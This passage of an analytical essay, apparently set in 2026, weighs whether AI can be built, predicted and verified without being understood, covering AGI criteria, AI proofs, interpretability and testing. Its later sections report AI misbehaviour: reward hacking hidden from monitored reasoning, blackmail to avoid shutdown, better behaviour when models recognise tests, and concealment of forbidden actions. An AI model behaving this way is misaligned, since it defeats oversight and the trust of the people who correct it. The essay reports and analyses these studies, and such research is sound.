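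Three weeks later Deutsch seemed to accept a different kind of sign. Altman was in Berlin on 24 September to collect an award when his hosts surprised him with a live link to Deutsch in Oxford, according to TelecomLive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*. Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would reconcile gravity with quantum physics. The model could also explain how it did so, including "why it decided to work on that", as Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* quotes him. Altman asked whether this would convince Deutsch, who replied, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

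The two answers are compatible, because the first is about how people will come to build an AGI and the second is about how they could recognise one. But the second is a concession. A story is an output, and Deutsch had long denied that outputs could show whether a system is an AGI. His reason for the exception, as The Decoder quotes it, is that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", because thinking is mainly about choosing what to care about. He also agreed to call a hypothetical language model an AGI without asking whether its builders had a theory. He didn't say that such a model would be built, but he described an event that would prove his forecast wrong.

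Deutsch was no more optimistic by December 2025, when he told The Spectator Australia (*David Deutsch*, 2025) that the AI community was "nowhere near achieving" AGI and that existing language models were not the way to it. He said this before the proofs of 2026, which come closer to Altman's test than anything he had seen by then.

The Riemann proof meets the first condition by solving a problem that people had failed to solve for 167 years, but it fails the second. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, gave up after more than 250,000 pages and called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop". KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) reports that nobody had yet understood the proof two days after its release. Everyone can now be certain that the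 hypothesis is true, but the proof is not an explanation in Deutsch's sense.

OpenAI's paper on fluids is long, but mathematicians can read it. It does not clearly meet the third condition, because the problem had been on a famous list of prize questions since 2000 and nobody needed to discover that it was worth solving. A smaller result came in August 2026, after Anthropic asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but found something else on the way, offered to write this up as a paper, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Deutsch could say that Claude had not chosen its own problem, because a person had set the original task. But human mathematicians also get their first problems from supervisors, and many of their discoveries are by-products.

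Quantum gravity would be harder than any of these in one respect, because a computer can check a proof but only observation can show that a theory of physics is true. The relevant experiments may be far beyond anyone's ability to run.

### Reasons for saying that this is not AGI

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect, said that deep learning had produced "truly impressive abilities but no intelligence" (quoted by Afifi-Sabet, 2026, in *QOTD*). In *The Book of Why* (2018), he argued that a system which only finds patterns in data can't tell causes from associations. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down won't bring one. This is a good argument about a system that only observes. But language models train on text in which people describe what happened when they intervened, and models that write and run programs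 get the results of their own actions. Whether they have a sound grasp of causes now has to be tested case by case.

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, holds that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, and that skill alone doesn't prove it. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) revisits his 2024 remark that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". He thought language models had drawn money and talent away from better ideas. The rise from under 1% to 70.3% in eight months is awkward for him, because his tests were supposed to resist systems that rely on memory. It doesn't refute him, since he never said passing one of his tests would prove that a system is an AGI, and nobody can know what the neglected ideas would have achieved.

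Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute is more cautious. According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she regards AI as an "alien intelligence" that people lack adequate ways to measure. She recalls Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with his hoof. A psychologist found that he was watching his questioners, who relaxed without knowing it when he reached the right number. An exam whose questions resemble the training text could mislead people in a similar way. A new proof can't mislead them like this, because nobody knew the answer and so nobody could have given it away. But Mitchell's caution applies to conclusions about general ability. The test with the bookcase suggests that we can infer very little from a system's results in mathematics about how well it will do at things a child finds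 easy.

Roitblat (2025) argues in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that people still do the difficult part. He lists 17 things that they contribute to a language model, among them the training text, the number of layers, the task and the choice of problems. The machine contributes only the adjustment of the weights. He thinks this leaves it unable to solve problems that need insight, such as whether 31 dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. Trying out arrangements would take a very long time. The insight is that opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes can't cover the board.

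Roitblat says that models can repeat insights that people have published but could not find one that nobody has had. Claude's late suggestion in the Riemann proof is hard to reconcile with that, since there was no published solution to repeat. Roitblat's complaint that people choose the problems has held up better.

### Did the builders know enough after all?

Roitblat's list of what the builders knew and decided can also be used to defend the view that understanding comes first. They knew why deep networks had failed to learn, how to compute billions of slopes at once, and roughly how much a larger model would lower the error. On this view, AI is no exception, because its builders understood the training process they built, and that process produced the rest of the system.

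This is partly true, since nobody got a language model by connecting parts at random. But it saves the claim by changing what has to be understood. Deutsch wanted a theory of how minds create explanations, and the builders of these systems had none. If it is enough to understand a process that might produce a mind, then programmers who simulate evolution or train a network on a fixed objective already meet the requirement, yet Deutsch says they will fail.

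The opposite view is that the record has refuted the strong claim outright. This seems right if the claim is about complex things in general. A system that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis is complex by any reasonable standard, and the people who made it can't explain how it does so. One could object that Thompson's circuit, with only 32 cells, was hardly a complex machine, but that objection doesn't apply to this system.

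Deutsch's claim is only about AGI in his stricter sense, and a believer in it can still say that nobody has built one. But the claim has less support than it had in 2012, when he could point to six decades without progress and to programs that each did one thing. Someone who makes the same forecast now has to explain why a method that has already produced so many abilities without a theory won't also produce AGI in that sense.

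### An argument that practice must come first

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, takes the opposite view to Deutsch. For systems like language models, he writes, "practice necessarily precedes theory", and theory may never catch up. He argues by contradiction. Suppose someone could fully explain a language model, which he takes to mean describing its behaviour for every input in rules that people can read. These rules would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers wrote in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into IF-THEN rules. But expert systems are much weaker than language models. He concludes that no such rules exist, and that whatever makes language models better must be the part that nobody can explain.

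Cheng uses "expert system" in two senses. He means any set of rules when he says that a full set of rules would be an expert system, but only the ones people managed to write when he says that expert systems are weaker. Someone in 1965 could have argued in the same way that no list of instructions can beat a chess grandmaster, because every chess program so far had lost.

A trained model is a list of instructions, made up of billions of numbers and directions for multiplying and adding them. One of Turing's human computers could carry them out with a pencil, given an enormous amount of time. Cheng could reply, correctly, that nobody would understand the model by doing so. But then the obstacle would be the length of the list, and he explicitly rejects that explanation. He says the obstacle is one of principle, because the variables in a skill all depend on one another continuously, while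 language and logic come in separate pieces. His example is a cook in an ancient Chinese story, whose best cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the gap between the bones and much else at once. But the planets also all pull on one another continuously, and Newton described this in a short law. Language models also run on digital computers, which handle only separate values.

Cheng also asks too much of an explanation. A baker who knows about yeast and gluten can't predict exactly how every dough will turn out, but she understands bread well enough to fix a failed loaf.

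He adds that language models could not explain themselves, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a complex formal system from fully describing itself. The theorem limits what such a system can prove, but it doesn't rule out self-description. Programmers can write programs that print their own complete source code, for example. The human brain can't fully explain its own workings, but this doesn't support his argument, since people understand clocks without understanding their own brains.

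His historical evidence is better, though it supports a weaker conclusion. He points out that between 1948, when Claude Shannon analysed the prediction of English text letter by letter, and 2020, no theory predicted that next-word prediction on a huge scale would lead to reasoning and conversation. This shows that practice came first in this case, but it doesn't show that it had to. He also says that Watt improved the steam engine without waiting for thermodynamics. But Watt knew how the existing engine wasted heat before he built a better one.

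## Can builders predict and correct AI systems they cannot explain?

People outside the field are often alarmed to learn that AI developers can't explain how their own systems work. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that this alarm is justified, and called the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

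People have not always needed to understand how something works before building or using it. Surgeons have relied on anaesthetics since 1846 without a full explanation of how they work, and Newcomen's engines pumped water out of mines for a century before Carnot published his theory of heat engines. AI developers have one advantage over anaesthetists. They can read every number inside a model, change one and run the model again on exactly the same question, which nobody can do with a patient.

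Doctors made up for not knowing how ether and lithium work by measuring their effects, but measurement is less dependable for AI. Ether has not changed since 1846, so every operation added to what doctors knew about it. Developers replace their models every few months, and evidence about the old model may not apply to the new one. Ether also has one main use, while people use a language model for almost anything they can put into words. And lithium acts on the body the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial, but a model may behave better when its instructions look like a test.

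Amodei thinks that not understanding AI systems already causes practical problems. Developers can't reliably prevent jailbreaks, which are tricks that get around a model's safety training, because the only way to discover one is to try it. Companies avoid using AI where a few mistakes could be very harmful. Mortgage lenders can't use it for some decisions, because the law requires them to explain why they turned somebody down.

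### Less talk of cheating, more cheating

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text to find out what a model is doing. Monitoring is an easy way to catch reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by a shortcut that doesn't do the task. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes ten tests might write one that just prints the ten expected answers.

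Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results of a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, or "hacking", was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too (the passage is reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026, a thread on the forum LessWrong). Hacking-related words became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

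If the model had taken 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 1,260 at the end, the number it didn't mention would have quadrupled, from 112 to about 459, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. A developer who counted the hacking words would still have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it, and training reinforces whatever raises the score. In a comparable run where the scoring no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change in the penalised run. The run was small and was not part of product development. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses it to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write while reasoning.

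Amodei had similarly warned that developers should treat the results of tools that look inside a model like a hidden exam, because training a model to do well on them would destroy their value as an independent check. People can foresee this problem from how training works, without knowing what a single weight does, but they could not have predicted the figure of 36.4%.

Written reasoning may become less informative even if developers never penalise it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

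### Training on examples and training on reasons

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model with access to a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct this behavior.

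The researchers first tried the obvious method of training a model on near-copies of the test. They generated about 10,000 examples in which an AI had a similar opportunity to do wrong and didn't take it, but training on these only reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. They then produced new examples in which the AI also discussed the ethics of its choice, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this training text, about 85 million tokens, it fell to about 1%.

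Next they tried examples that were much less like the test, in which a person facing a dilemma asks for advice and the AI gives a thoughtful answer. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as the 85 million tokens of near-copies. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. Training on near-copies can therefore make a test less informative without solving the problem the test was meant to reveal.

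The researchers had a partial diagnosis to guide them. They concluded that Anthropic's training had left a gap, rather than that it had rewarded bad behaviour. Nearly all the safety training consisted of ordinary chat, with no examples of an AI using tools to act by itself. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous machines. Two results support this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

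Watt made a similar discovery when he found where Newcomen's engine was wasting heat. But Watt could explain why his separate condenser worked, while Kutasov and colleagues can't fully explain several of their results. They added reasons to the training text, which didn't show anyone how the model worked. Small details of the method also had large effects. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's principles more closely, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. They acknowledge that gaps in their understanding limit how well they can predict how the methods will work in new settings.

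The effect of an example also depends on what a model has already learned. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about how they were supposed to behave, then gave them ordinary alignment training, which uses examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed. A developer therefore can't predict what a set of examples will teach a model just by reading them.

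Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the advice conversations in May, because only some methods carry over to new situations. Developers mostly have to find out which ones do by trying them.

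Trial and error can still work very well when there is a good way to measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour on one chip, and tried again if the score was too low. The best methods significantly reduced all ten problems. They also worked in tests the agents had not used, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same tests, but their methods did worse. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results.

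This is strong evidence against the improvement part of the weak claim, at least for measurable faults. Chen and colleagues chose these ten partly because public tests for them already existed. Nobody has a comparable score for faults that haven't been noticed yet or that appear only when a model isn't being tested.

### What researchers can see inside a model

Interpretability researchers hope to find such faults by looking at the mechanism. Amodei wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal a tendency to lie or seek power, and said he would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027.

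The basic difficulty is finding out which parts of a network represent which concepts. In 2025 Amodei wrote that a few neurons in a language model had an obvious meaning, but the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. He attributed this to networks using combinations of neurons, which lets them represent more concepts. A network of 1,000 neurons could represent only 1,000 concepts with one neuron for each, but it has 499,500 different pairs of neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second network to look for meaningful combinations, which they call features. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024, including one for music that expresses discontent. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, of which 30 million would be 3%.

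Recent work suggests that individual neurons may be easier to understand than he thought. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most individual neurons are understandable, and estimated that roughly 90% of those in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. Anthropic researchers reported in November that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time. If these results hold for the largest models, researchers can interpret much of a network directly, without first searching for combinations of neurons. They would still have to work out how millions of neurons together produce an answer.

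Builders can already follow the steps a model takes to answer some simple questions. When a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and the features for "Texas" and "capital" together activate one for Austin. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a newer tool for reading out the concepts a model is using partway through its calculation. It measures how small changes to the numbers inside the network would affect later ones, and averages the results over many pieces of text. The first version weighted all the measurements equally, but some were so noisy that they spoiled the average. The new version sorts the measurements into groups and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. It identified intermediate steps more reliably, though the researchers describe this result as preliminary.

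Researchers can also change the patterns they find inside a model, and doing so has exposed a serious fault in a set of alignment tests. When Anthropic ran its existing tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour had dropped to zero. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that went with recognising a test, subtracted it while the model was running, and repeated the tests. The rate rose to about 8%, and might have risen further if they had removed the effect completely.

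Ordinary testing would not have revealed this, because the fault lay in how the model responded to being tested. To discover it, the researchers needed to find one relevant pattern and know how to remove it, but they didn't need a complete explanation of the model.

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind had by then given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, in favour of solving particular safety problems. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team has made a similar change, from seeking a full account of how models work to doing research that is likely to help within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the need to investigate why Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do. Both teams can explain parts of a model's behaviour, but neither has the general check-up that Amodei hoped for.

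### Is testing enough?

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, 2025). Whether this worry is reasonable depends on how much we can learn about future systems by testing present ones.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has argued that developers should borrow the safety practices of other engineering professions. He wants them to write a detailed specification of what an AI should do, even if it takes 300 pages, then build the AI to meet it and test whether it does. He thinks people who worry about AI causing human extinction have made "one of the dumbest mistakes" by rejecting such practices.

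Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now researches AI safety, is one of the people Achiam was criticising. He used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles and a sensor for a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They could not test the sensor there beforehand, but they knew exactly what it was supposed to measure and how accurately. They also understood it well enough to calculate how it should respond to heat and radiation, and they compared these calculations with tests on the ground. If a test gave an unexpected result, they knew they had missed something, even if the sensor had passed.

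Byrnes agrees that AI needs this kind of engineering but doesn't think a long specification would provide it. He imagines an AI that can found and run a company as successfully as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have written down what Bezos should do in every situation, because Amazon later went into businesses, such as cloud computing, that didn't yet exist. An AI entrepreneur would be valuable because its owners don't know what it should do next.

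Byrnes says nobody knows how to design an AI to obey even a rule that specifies only what it must not do, such as break the law, in every situation. He admits he doesn't know how to get the understanding he asks for, and suspects the specification would have to describe the AI's motives instead of its actions.

A reader told Byrnes that his argument seems strange to many people because AI companies already write long specifications, which keep getting longer. These cover what a model should do when somebody asks for a biological weapon or medical advice, or asks whether it is conscious. Another reader suggested that developers could at least make a model resist certain attacks 99.99% of the time. Byrnes thinks this may well be possible but compares it to making a car 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry, indoor track. The same car might fail almost every time at high speed in cold rain. He calls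 working consistently in mild conditions reliability and working in harsh ones robustness, and says language models have much more reliability than robustness. He thinks jailbreaks show this, since nobody has made a model that can't be jailbroken despite years of work.

The Comet's cabin and the navy's lime juice also failed after conditions changed, which supports Byrnes's distinction. But Achiam's approach has worked in fields that lacked a deep theory. Engineers made the F-1 rocket engine safe by setting off bombs inside it, without fully understanding the waves that had destroyed earlier versions. AI developers can do the equivalent by attacking their own models before anyone else does. The F-1's engineers had two advantages over AI developers, though. The bombs produced disturbances about as large as any the engine would face, and an engine that blew up on a test stand didn't endanger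 anyone outside.

Byrnes thinks a safe test of very capable AI can't reproduce a world in which millions of AIs are inventing new technologies, and that if those AIs turned against people, there might be no second attempt. People who expect gradual progress reply that each system will be only slightly more capable than the last, so developers can correct problems as they appear. Byrnes compares this to checking whether a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere by first setting off one a tenth of the planned size, then one a fifth. Even if the atmosphere didn't ignite in those tests, they wouldn't show that the next bomb was safe.

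Physicists in the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that burning air would lose energy by radiation faster than it could produce it, so the fire would go out. They had good reasons to trust the theory of nuclear reactions they used, and nobody has a similar theory for AI. But the comparison assumes that people couldn't recover from the first serious AI failure. If AI causes smaller accidents first, people can learn from them, as they did with aircraft. Neither Byrnes nor Achiam can show which is more likely by pointing to other technologies.

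### What mathematics could guarantee

In *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman (2026) argues that mathematics is critical to understanding a technology's theoretical foundation precisely and rigorously. He is asking for the kind of knowledge that Byrnes says is missing. A theorem can cover every possible input, including those nobody thought to test. By comparison, a model that passes all 10,000 random tests could still fail on about three in every 10,000 requests, which would mean 300,000 failures a day if it answered a billion similar requests daily.

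Mathematicians can already prove some things about a trained network, but the results are often too weak to use. Suppose that no layer can more than double the difference between two inputs. Fifty layers can then enlarge the difference by at most 2^50, or about 10^15. This limit is correct, but it is too large to rule out a big change in the output when someone changes the input slightly. Real networks usually enlarge differences far less, but a proof has to allow for the worst case in every layer.

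A better theorem about differences would still not show that a model is harmless, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a harmful answer. Whether an answer is harmful may depend on who is asking and what they do next. Structural engineers, by contrast, can say exactly what they want to prove, such as that the stress in a beam stays below a certain figure. Mathematics could still help with narrower questions about AI, but researchers may first need to find the right quantities, as physicists did when they defined a measure of how long a plasma holds its heat before they could calculate what a fusion reactor needed.

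### Using answers that nobody understands

AI systems now produce their own designs and proofs, so people may soon depend on things that nobody has ever understood. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Amit Sahai (2026) imagines an AI designing a fusion power plant based on principles that nobody had thought of. The plant would produce one terawatt, roughly a quarter of the world's present electricity, and robots are ready to build it.

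Sahai, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, would want groups of people to understand why the design works before anyone approved it. They would need to know how to contain a failure, what happens to the energy stored in the machine when it shuts down, and what else they should be asking. He doesn't insist that people repeat work an AI can do more reliably, even proving that the plant is safe. But he writes that "a theorem can only exist within a model", so somebody has to judge whether the mathematical model describes the real plant and how good the experimental evidence for it is.

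People could hand over these judgements to AI too, and Sahai calls this a serious position. He objects that people would then live with enormous decisions whose reasons no human community understood. This objection is about who should be in control, and it would apply even if the AI were always right. He therefore wants many more mathematicians, whom society could call on to study important discoveries. He doubts that AI will make each of them so productive that fewer are needed, because people can only learn difficult ideas at a human pace.

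The builders could also start with a much smaller plant and run it for years, as doctors start with small trials. That would be sensible, but it might not show how a larger plant would behave. Small plasmas are a much poorer guide to large ones than Fermi's small piles of uranium were to his reactor, and a plant that works in a new way may have new kinds of failure that appear only at a larger size.

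The mathematician Henry Cohn goes further than Sahai. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), he writes that thousands of years of intellectual history have shown that "understanding and utility are inseparable". He argues that people who lack understanding ask the wrong questions, so even a correct answer may not be what they need. He considers an impenetrable solution barely progress. His example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem about whole numbers. Even if the proof is valid, Cohn says, it has had little of the influence one would hope for, because other mathematicians haven't been able to fully understand it.

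But Mochizuki's proof also differs from recent AI proofs in that nobody can be sure it is right. When a computer has checked every step of a proof, people can safely use the result without following the argument. For example, mathematicians had spent more than a century working out what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that, if it is true, the standard estimate of how many primes there are below a large number x is off by less than √x ln x/(8π). For x = 10^100, that is an error of less than 10^51 in a total of about 4 × 10^97. Alpöge's Lean proof of the hypothesis in November 2026 means that this bound no longer depends on an assumption, although hardly anyone can read the proof.

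Checked results are useful outside mathematics too. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that language models are making it feasible to prove software correct on a much larger scale. A company could then use a program that no employee understands, as long as the proof covers everything the company cares about.

Cohn's point about asking the wrong question matters for this condition. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts a list of customers alphabetically, and asks for a proof that the output is always in order. A program that deletes all the customers meets the requirement, because an empty list is never out of order. The company should also have asked for a proof that the output contains the same names as the input. To see this, its staff need to understand what they want from the program, but not how it works.

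Knowing what to ask is harder with physical designs. A computer could have checked every line of Moisseiff's calculations for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge without revealing that he had not asked what the wind would do once the deck began to move.
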